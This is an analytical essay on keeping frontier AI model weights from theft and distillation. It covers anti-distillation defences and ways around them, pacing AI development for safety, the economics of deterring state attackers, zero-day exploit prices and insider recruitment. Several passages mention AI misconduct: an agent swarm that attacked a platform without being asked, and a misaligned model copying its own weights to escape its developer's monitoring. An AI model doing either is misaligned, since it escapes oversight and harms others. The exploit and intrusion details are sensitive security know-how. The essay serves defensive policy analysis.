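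ChinaTalk thinks the total help to trailing companies is larger than IFP's figure, because distillation is only one way of following closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. A trailing company can also buy training datasets a few months late at a fraction of the price, read published research, pick up ideas as people talk, and copy cost-saving methods that others have shown to work. Better security for the weights would not prevent any of this.

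In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes the practice as an attack that involves capturing a model's outputs, working out how the model reasons and training a different model on the results. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came this way.

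The public numbers come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject. In February it reported 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them from MiniMax, which focused on coding by autonomous agents. In September it reported 151 million by Alibaba alone. According to 80,000 Hours, those took place over three months, or more than 1.6 million a day. Neither figure measures how much the exchanges improved the models trained on them.

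### Closing the leak

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, run classifiers that flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back through their interfaces. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures and they measure different things, so they cannot be compared or converted into months of lead.

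Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes several:

- Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data.
- Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models that learned from the reconstructions improved dramatically.
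- A coding agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine. The copier can check the code by running it and train on whatever works.

That last route is hard to close, and it leads to coding, the skill most useful to rivals because much of AI research is writing software.

By late November the defences seemed to be having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning. But the American government had tightened access to rented chips at about the same time, so either measure could explain any widening of the lag since then.

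Defences against distillation, if they work, make the weights more attractive to steal. A rival that can distil is about 6.5 months behind, and stealing the weights would close that gap. If it could no longer distil and fell 13 months behind, the benefit of an immediate theft would be four times as large. A three-month delay would then remove only 41% of that benefit, compared with 71% when the gap is 6.5 months.

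## What a lead of a few months can be used for

A developer that protects its lead can slow down and work on safety, let defenders use a new model before attackers have one, or keep advancing in the hope that a lead in AI research helps it get further ahead. The value of delaying theft by a month depends on which it chooses.

### Time for safety work

The best-known argument for using a lead for safety work is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive calls for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months an equally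 misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

An Anthropic co-founder thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that researchers wanted to study. Today's models do show them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

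Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) A leader that runs at a fraction p of its normal speed for T months makes pT months' worth of progress. This gives it (1 − p)T extra months for safety work and, if the rival's speed is fixed, shortens its lead by the same amount. With a seven-month lead, 14 months at half speed and seven months at a standstill both give seven extra months and leave the two sides level.

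A lead of seven to nine months is too short to cover the year or two that Amodei wants, so his plan includes lengthening the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposals, including tighter controls on chips, stronger security at AI companies and preventing the theft of weights. He expects these to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He also wants an agreement with China, which would relax the limit but is much harder to get.

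If a leader pauses with a lead of L months, a thief who gets every model s months after completion catches up after s months, instead of the L months its own researchers would need. If the thief learns nothing from the copies, it still doesn't overtake the leader until month L. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling. He counts time to secure the laboratories among the benefits of slowing down.

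Using part of a lead to improve security can lengthen a company's real lead. Suppose a company is seven months ahead of a thief's own research but would lose each model to the thief after one month, so its real lead is one month. It pauses development for six weeks to improve its security and afterwards keeps each model for four months. Its lead over the thief's own research falls to about five and a half months, but its real lead rises from one month to four.

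Anthropic is attempting something similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes steps the company has taken on its own. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is meant to improve alignment and the protection of the weights, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Staff must now train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

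Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure the delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead. But American laboratories are also rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and Google, according to the same article, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The seven-month lead belongs to the country as a whole, so a company that slows down alone uses up its much shorter lead over its nearest competitor. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate.

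Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts strategies into Plans A to D by how much time a developer can spend on safety. His Plan C assumes a leading company that is willing to slow down for several months. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a list of priorities for a responsible company in that position, which the roadmap describes as a very rough draft. Anthropic's six weeks would be a small version of Plan C. A much longer slowdown would require government involvement, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international effort from AI Futures Project, which also published *How to pace the US frontier*.

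### Does a month of safety cost a month of lead?

Amodei's limit assumes that China keeps its speed when America slows down. But in Gan's model of diffusion, a follower that learns from the leader slows down too. ChinaTalk argues on this basis that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it, and that holding finished models back for longer would shrink it less. If Chinese laboratories gain six months of progress by following closely, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from.

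Delaying the release of models gives researchers more time to test each one. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it doesn't postpone the arrival of dangerous models. It also doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can steal a model before its release.

Parrack thinks the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to chips, so he estimates that the American laboratory's research is 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If the square-root relationship also holds for smaller amounts of computing power, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

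Parrack's estimate doesn't fit the past few years very well. A side that does research almost twice as fast should be pulling away, but the measured lead has averaged about seven months since 2023. Chinese laboratories may make up the difference by following closely, or catching up may be easier than breaking new ground. Either effect would help a trailing rival while the leader slows down, until the rival has used up the leader's published results and released models. The estimate therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a long one.

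He adds that a steadier pace may not lose a lab any time. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and some of those delays came from the kind of accident that a steadier pace is supposed to prevent.

### A head start for defenders

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first. If defenders get it first, they can repair the flaws before attackers know about them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the early release of their strongest models for cyber work, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, to give some defenders this chance.

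The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, whether they steal it, build it or download it. According to 80,000 Hours, Mythos was the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and China will probably have an equally good one within months. As a rule of thumb, the group expects any worrying ability in an American model to appear in a Chinese one about six months later. A theft two months in would cut that head start from six months to two.

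How much this matters depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that they find all the flaws on the day they get the model and then fix them at a steady rate, so that the average flaw stays open for τ months. The share still open after s months is

e^(−s/τ).

The table uses two invented values for τ, one for software that updates itself and one for equipment that its owners seldom touch.

| Months until attackers have the model (s) | Flaws still open if fixes take two months on average | Flaws still open if fixes take six months on average |
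|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 85% |
| 3 | 22% | 61% |
| 5 | 8% | 43% |
| 7 | 3% | 31% |

If fixes take two months on average, the first three months of delay bring most of the benefit. If they take six, a one-month delay achieves little, and nearly a third of the flaws are still open after seven months. A flaw counts as fixed only once users have installed the update, and attackers can use a published update to find the flaw on machines that don't have it yet. The head start helps only defenders who have access to the model and the staff to act on what it finds.

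The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, delaying its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. This total is a poor measure of how much safer the weights are, because an outdated program on a test machine counts the same as an open route to the weights. But it suggests that even a well-funded AI company still had a lot of repair work to do in late 2026. Most organisations that would face an attacker with a stolen model have far fewer people to do such work.

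### Research that compounds

If AI speeds up AI research, a month of lead may be worth more later than it is now. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main result is that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

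METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It puts the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, allowing for other sources of error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

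Staff estimates were much higher. Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was helping.

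Public data show less sign of acceleration. Epoch's index, which covers released models from all companies, has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent record of public models alone could be explained by one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, three of which finished training between July and October. The two sets of data are compatible, but the evidence for acceleration comes from one company, and most of it is secret.

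If the acceleration is real, its effect on the value of a theft depends on whether the thief speeds up too. If both sides double their speed and the lead stays at seven months, a stolen model is worth twice as much, and a three-month delay still removes 67% of the benefit. If only the owner doubles its speed, the gap between them grows from 8.2 points to 22 within a year, and the thief would need 19 months to close it without stealing the model. An immediate theft is then worth more than seven times as much as before, and a three-month delay removes only 29% of the benefit.

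The stolen model might also speed up the thief's research. If METR's figures are right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's speed. A thief that got all of this help, and had none before, would gain about 0.7 months of extra research for each month it used the copy. The real gain would be smaller, because a leading Chinese laboratory already has capable assistants and has fewer chips to run experiments or many copies of the model. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would still do research 1.9 times as fast after a theft made the two sides' models equal, so it could rebuild a lead unless the thefts continued.

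Researchers don't agree on how far compounding will go. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast proved too low, which is a reason to take compounding more seriously, but it doesn't show whether the next doubling will be as easy as the last.

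Amodei's main proposal for slowing this process would give thieves a new advantage. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and he wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is about as long as OpenAI usually takes to beat its own record, so companies might end up developing each model mostly with help from the one before. A thief wouldn't have to wait, so if it could use a stolen copy after 30 days, it could put the new model to work on its own research one to two months before the owner was allowed to. The longer the required wait, the longer security has to delay theft.

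The scenario *AI 2027* imagines such a theft. China steals the leading American company's model when AI is already speeding up research, so the copy helps it build better models of its own. The story illustrates how theft and compounding could combine, but its events are invented, so it is not evidence that such a theft is likely. In thezvi's reading, METR's result puts research speed several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but that is not evidence about whether China can steal the weights.

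### How much lead is enough

A lead of a few months can be used to argue for or against slowing down. Amodei sees it as room to slow down. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". 80,000 Hours cites his remark as a typical reason not to slow down.

Qian asked people in Washington who favour a larger lead how large it must be for them to feel comfortable with pacing. Nobody had a clear answer, and policy seemed to imply that larger was always better. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". Qian warns that without a threshold, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. The threshold is missing partly because people add other worries to the measured gap. One such worry is that China generates about twice as much electricity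 as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a higher benchmark score matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. He also warns that a very large lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and so give it a reason to act soon.

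The objection is strong when a lead is only a general goal, but weaker once a developer says what the lead is for. A company that wants 60 days to test a model needs to keep the weights secure for at least that long and be able to accept the lost progress. A government that wants owners of slow-moving equipment to fix most of its flaws needs much longer. These figures are uncertain but finite, and people can debate them in advance.

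It is less certain that anyone would stop at the figure. A company can justify a lead by what it will do with it later, but its rivals see only a competitor to catch. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, complains that Anthropic's strategy of leading to set a good example induces others to race as well. On this view, better security could make matters worse if a developer that feels safe from theft has more to gain by running ahead.

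Anthropic's six-week delay is slight evidence against that view, since the company gave up some of its lead without a law or an incident forcing it to. It has also said it will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. That decision will be a better test than the first, because the company will have already used up part of its lead and will know what its competitors did in the meantime.

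## Making theft cost more than it is worth

How long a developer keeps its lead depends partly on whether anyone thinks stealing its model weights is worth the expense. Deliberately raising that expense is called cost imposition. If the expense is high enough, attackers will choose to do something else.

An attacker who weighs the matter coolly goes ahead when

pV > C + O.

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is how much more the weights are worth to the attacker than the best cheaper alternative, C is the money the operation costs, and O is what the same people and tools would have achieved against another target. If the attacker could get an equally good model just as quickly by training, distilling or downloading one, V is zero and the theft is pointless.

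A defender can influence all four terms. Stronger barriers lower p and raise C. Delaying the theft lowers V, because a rival gets less from a model that arrives late. A defence that only a state's best specialists can beat raises O, because those specialists always have other work they could be doing.

### An example in money

All the figures here are assumed. A state is seven months behind in AI development and values a copy of a new model at $2 billion if it can use the copy on the day the model is finished. Its operation costs $300 million and has an even chance of success. The operation also occupies specialists who would otherwise have gathered intelligence worth $200 million. The expected gain is $1 billion and the total cost is $500 million, so the state attacks.

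The table shows how the decision changes with the circumstances. Its values come from the earlier formula, in which a stolen model's advantage shrinks steadily as the thief's own models catch up.

| Circumstances | Chance (p) | Value (V) | Expected gain (pV) | Cost (C + O) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | $0.5bn | Yes |
| The operation costs twice as much | 50% | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | $0.8bn | Yes |
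| Success is less likely | 20% | $2.0bn | $0.4bn | $0.5bn | No |
| The copy is usable three months later | 50% | $0.65bn | $0.33bn | $0.5bn | No |
| Three months late, but the thief gets every model for a year | 50% | $2.9bn | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | Yes |
| Open models are only two months behind | 50% | $0.16bn | $0.08bn | $0.5bn | No |
| Defences against distillation leave the thief 13 months behind | 10% | $6.9bn | $0.69bn | $0.5bn | Yes |

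A three-month delay deters the state, even though the theft is no more expensive and no less likely to succeed. With lasting access, the state attacks despite the delay. In the last row, blocking distillation makes the weights so much more valuable that the state attacks even with a 10% chance of success.

The state can only estimate p in advance, and if its estimate is too high, it may go ahead even when the true p is too low to justify an attack. The example also leaves out the consequences of being caught.

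### What a state pays

RAND's top class of operation has a budget of up to $1 billion, about what Stuxnet reportedly cost, so states will apparently sometimes spend that much on one target. But the Stuxnet figure is second-hand, and the attack was sabotage, which may have been worth more to its sponsors than a theft would be.

RAND also collected some figures on national programmes, most of them several years old:

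- The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion for training.
- The director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.
- North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10% to 20% of its military budget.

The United States or China could afford a $1 billion operation spread over several years, but it would cost North Korea more than its cyber spending for a year.

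Even these comparisons overstate what a strong state pays, because it can reuse its tools. In RAND's example, an exploit that takes over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit pays much less to use it in another attack, although it may lose the exploit if the defender notices it.

For a strong state, O is therefore probably more important than C. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year by RAND's estimate, but they seldom run an OC5 one. If an ordinary operation can steal the weights, the state uses up only one of many available slots, but a theft that requires a top-priority operation competes with whatever else the leadership wants most. Moving from SL3 to SL4 may therefore raise the attacker's total cost by more than the extra money it has to spend.

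### Stealing or rebuilding

Brundage's standard is that stealing weights should cost much more than recreating them. He thinks nuclear weapons already meet this standard, because a country that wants one will generally find it more cost-effective to build its own than to steal one.

Suppose the thief could train an equivalent model for T dollars, and would do so if the theft failed. The theft then saves T with probability p, so on money alone it pays if

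C + O < pT.

If a model costs $1 billion to train and a thief has an even chance of stealing it, the attempt is worth making if it costs less than $500 million. Brundage's standard is therefore stricter than deterrence requires, which leaves some margin in case the thief's odds are better than the defender thinks.

Rising training costs make the standard harder to meet. A $1 billion operation would have cost almost 13 times the reported $78 million spent training GPT-4, but it would cost only a fifth as much as recreating a model that took $5 billion to train. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet before long, if they didn't already. Once a model has been trained, the price of matching it falls as methods improve. If that price halves every eight months, as the computing power needed did between 2012 and 2023, the standard is hardest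 to meet when the model is new and most worth stealing.

Recreating a model takes advanced chips as well as money. A state without enough chips may be unable to train an equivalent model this year at any price, so stealing one would save it months.

Brundage expects that attackers will sometimes want to steal a model's weights rather than imitate the model, for example when the quality of the underlying base model matters a lot. Some people argue that the weights aren't worth protecting because rivals can get nearly the same thing cheaply, and some cite the claim that DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. Brundage replies that the total cost was far higher, and that later models will cost much more to match. He had also seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek's R1 relied on distillation, and R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. The estimate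 that Chinese companies still trail by six or seven months, even with distillation, supports his view.

### Who gains what

V varies enormously between thieves. Banerjee lists the main motives for theft in a post he describes as hastily written, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a set of valuations.

| Motive | Likely thief | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | A state or company | Probably little, because the developer has more chips and can offer lower prices |
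| Selling the weights | Anyone with a buyer | Perhaps $100 million or more from a state, though Banerjee doubts the financial value |
| Speeding up AI research | A rival state | Potentially a great deal, if the model is unreleased and good at research |
| Using the model without its refusals | A state or terrorist group | Help with surveillance, weapons or attacks |
| Publishing the weights | An activist | The satisfaction of making the model free |
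| Escaping the developer's control | The model itself | The ability to run on computers that the developer doesn't monitor |

A developer can plausibly make theft unprofitable for thieves who want money. A thief with a 50% chance of selling the weights for $100 million should spend less than $50 million, a twentieth of the top-class budget. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights.

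Selling access would also be risky for a state that wants to keep the theft secret. The developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running the stolen model. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights because exposure would be diplomatically costly.

Activists and terrorists don't measure their gains in money, so in practice they are limited by what they can afford. Making an attack more expensive would do little to stop a misaligned model from copying its own weights, because the model doesn't need to buy tools or hire people. The developer instead has to make the copying less likely to succeed.

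Thieves who want a model for AI research are the hardest to deter by raising the cost of theft. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast and that its developer uses only internally. A country that stole it could use it to overtake the leader. He thinks stealing a model before release may be much less valuable if it doesn't speed up research like this.

### "Significant expense" in company policy

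Anthropic explicitly aimed to make theft expensive in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. For ASL-3, Anthropic (2023) promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them "without significant expense", but it gave no figure. A rough sketch of ASL-4 suggested that theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees and the model itself helped the thief.

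By May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was defined by a list of attackers. It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It therefore no longer set even a vague minimum cost of theft for the states most likely to want the weights.

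Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. The company was relying on a low V in the inequality instead of a high C. The model may be of little use for weapons, but a state could also want it to help its own AI companies catch up.

The same version narrowed the promise about insiders by excluding all who were sophisticated and all who were state-compromised. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month.

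The 2025 policy still required stronger security for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, including at least an ASL-4 standard that protected against theft by states. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that protection at RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but it did not lower any existing safeguard.

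In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The company replaced some of its commitments with published, nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. The security aim in its Frontier Safety Roadmap is to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. One early goal was to start "moonshot" research into unusually strong security, and the company reported in April that it had done so.

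The original wording was hard to check in practice. Anthropic can test whether its systems stop a known technique, but it can't easily find out what a theft would cost a foreign intelligence service. A list of attackers is easier to check, but it sets no requirement for attackers left off it, even though making theft more expensive for them would still have some value.

### Cost imposition in American cyber strategy

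Governments can also make theft less worthwhile. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress had set up to design a national strategy, recommended "layered cyber deterrence". The three layers were to shape how other states behave, deny attackers the benefits of an attack, and impose costs on them. A well-defended AI company contributes mainly to the second layer. The third depends on the government's ability to retaliate, which a company doesn't have.

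US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a related approach called persistent engagement in 2018. Its operators stay in constant contact with hostile hackers and try to disrupt them close to the source. Hackers who have to repair and defend their own systems have less time to attack others, so this approach mostly raises O in the inequality.

The main criticism is that large states absorb such costs. RAND's points about big budgets and reusable tools support this. So does Brundage's observation that attackers have reportedly penetrated American infrastructure so thoroughly that it will take years just to understand the damage. That is evidence that the strategy hasn't made attacks too expensive for states, but nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without it. The owners of power grids and water systems also spend far less on protecting each target than an AI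 company could spend on protecting a few sets of weights.

### Where expense can stop a state

Expense can deter a state from stealing weights that add little to what it could get elsewhere, such as those of older models or of any model that open ones have nearly matched. It is also more likely to deter states with small programmes, and strong states whose best teams would have to drop something more important. In all of these cases, an extra $100 million or a few more months of work could plausibly change the decision.

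Raising the cost of theft does little to deter a government that believes a stolen model would decide who leads in AI. Suppose such a government values the model at $100 billion and the operation would cost $1 billion. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1%. Doubling the cost raises that threshold only to 2%, so the developer would still have to prevent theft almost completely to deter the attack.

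Delay changes the threshold more. If the thief trails by seven months and can't use the copy until month five, the model's value to the thief falls to about $8 billion, and the attack is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 12%. This assumes a single theft and a value that falls as the thief catches up. A government that expects the model to give it a permanent advantage would still attack with a much lower chance of success.

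## Making attackers spend zero-days, human sources and secrecy

Even a government that would pay any price for a model has assets that money can't quickly replace, such as an unfixed software flaw, an employee willing to betray her company or an intrusion that nobody has noticed. A state that uses them for one theft may lose them for its other operations. In the earlier inequality, these losses fall mostly under O, what the same people and tools could have achieved elsewhere.

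### How scarce zero-days are

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker has not published a fix for, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Attackers seldom need zero-days against careless organisations, because exploits for known flaws still work on machines that nobody has updated. According to Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, attackers use zero-days against targets that install updates diligently. Prompt updating is therefore the first defence that forces an attacker to use a zero-day.

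Ablon and Bogart, two RAND researchers, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had developed them between 2002 and 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Exploits the group had bought from others lasted 1.4 years on average.

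So a zero-day can stay usable for a long time if nobody notices its use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and may be unusual. The sample also measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival spy agency finds the same flaw in secret. That second objection matters less here, because an exploit stops working against an up-to-date AI company once a fix is public. Flaws in the software that runs company networks may not last as long. A later RAND study put the average for enterprise IT infrastructure at 1,115 days, or about three years.

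The group took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. But an attacker may have only one or two for a particular product at a given time, and using them in a theft puts them at risk.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly count of zero-days used by attackers, lists 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google attributed at least ten of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals. The true totals are higher, since the count includes only uses that somebody detected and disclosed. Still, a theft that took four zero-days would use 40% of the number Google linked to Chinese espionage groups in all of 2025.

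### What they cost

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and sell them on, often to governments. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which examines attacks on network equipment, collects several brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to these amounts:

| What the exploit does | Offer |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5–7 million |
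| Takes over a desktop computer through Chrome | $1.5 million |
| Escapes from a virtual machine (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| Takes over a Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 |
| Gains administrator rights on a Linux machine | $100,000 |

An iPhone exploit is worth 50 to 70 times as much as one for a firewall. SecurityWeek attributes part of the gap to better phone defences, which increasingly force attackers to combine several flaws. Crowdfense's highest offer for a phone exploit tripled from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised $20 million. These are offers, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks well below invoices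 and government disclosures as evidence of actual prices.

At Crowdfense's prices, exploits to breach a firewall, gain administrator rights on a Linux server and escape from a virtual machine would together cost $700,000. That is less than a thousandth of the top budget on RAND's scale. China may not have to pay, because its rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report new flaws to the government.

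The purchase price is only part of what a state risks. The expected loss from using a zero-day is roughly

d(R + W),

where d is the chance that its use reveals the flaw, R is the cost of a replacement, and W is what other operations lose in the meantime. If the three exploits cost $700,000 to replace and the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 80%, the expected replacement cost rises only from $70,000 to $560,000. But if the same firewall flaw also gives the state access to twenty foreign ministries, W could be enormous. Good monitoring therefore costs an attacker most when the attacker's tools are also in use elsewhere.

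### Why a segmented network takes several

If a network is poorly divided, one flaw can be enough to take it over. Many companies and government agencies use Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets staff log in from outside. It often connects directly to the organisation's directory of user accounts. According to TrendAI, one group that broke into these devices stole their directory password and made itself administrator of the whole network without needing a second zero-day.

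Suppose instead that an AI developer installs every update and keeps its weights in a separate part of the network. An outside attacker might then have to take four steps:

1. Break into the login device or firewall, which leads to an office network that holds no weights.
2. Gain administrator rights on a machine there.
3. Get through the gateway between the office network and the computers that run the models.
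4. Break out of the virtual machine or other compartment that separates the weights from ordinary programs.

Each step takes another zero-day unless the attacker finds a stolen password, a configuration mistake or an employee who will help. The products at each boundary also need to differ, because an attacker can use the same flaw against two firewalls of the same make.

Long exploit chains are already common in attacks on hardened products. Charrier and colleagues found that several 2025 attacks on phones used three or more flaws to reach a single objective. Stuxnet used four zero-days.

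Each step also gives the attacker another chance to make a mistake. If each of the four steps has a 20% chance of alerting the defender (an invented figure), the chance of at least one alert is 59%. An investigator who notices the fourth step can trace the attacker's path back and may find the other three flaws.

### What one discovery gives away

One discovery on Ivanti's devices also exposed other break-ins. UNC5221, a group that Google links to China, installed a family of malicious programs on the devices. One program used a digital certificate to recognise its operators. When investigators searched for the same certificate elsewhere, they found two more compromised machines, first seen in July 2024, six months before the public learned of the flaw that the group was known to have used. TrendAI infers that the attackers either had an earlier, still unknown zero-day or were running a test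 system.

The group lost some secrecy and perhaps two footholds because of the discovery, but it did not stop. Ivanti fixed another flaw on 11 February 2025, and by mid-March UNC5221 was exploiting it on devices whose owners hadn't installed the update, so the group didn't use a zero-day for that campaign. TrendAI describes flaws in such equipment as "affordable enough to burn".

The SolarWinds attackers had much more at stake. Once investigators found the planted update, they could tell all 18,000 affected organisations what to look for. A state that reuses a method widely gets more out of it, but also loses more when a well-monitored target detects it.

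### Recruiting people

A human source can get around many technical barriers, because the developer has already given her access. To recruit one, an intelligence service has to find an employee with the right access, learn what might persuade her, approach her without being reported and give her a safe way to communicate. This can take months or years. If she changes teams, backs out or gets caught, the service has to start again, and its recruiters may be exposed.

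A developer can make human sources scarcer by giving fewer people access. It can also adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody can copy the weights or change their protection without a second authorised person's approval. The table assumes that each employee has an independent 1% chance of being recruitable. The 1% figure is invented.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is recruitable | Chance that at least two are |
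|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

The two-person rule barely changes the attacker's chances when 500 people are on the list, but cuts them by about nine-tenths when 20 are. The rule and a shorter list work much better together than separately. An attacker who has to approach more people is also more likely to be reported.

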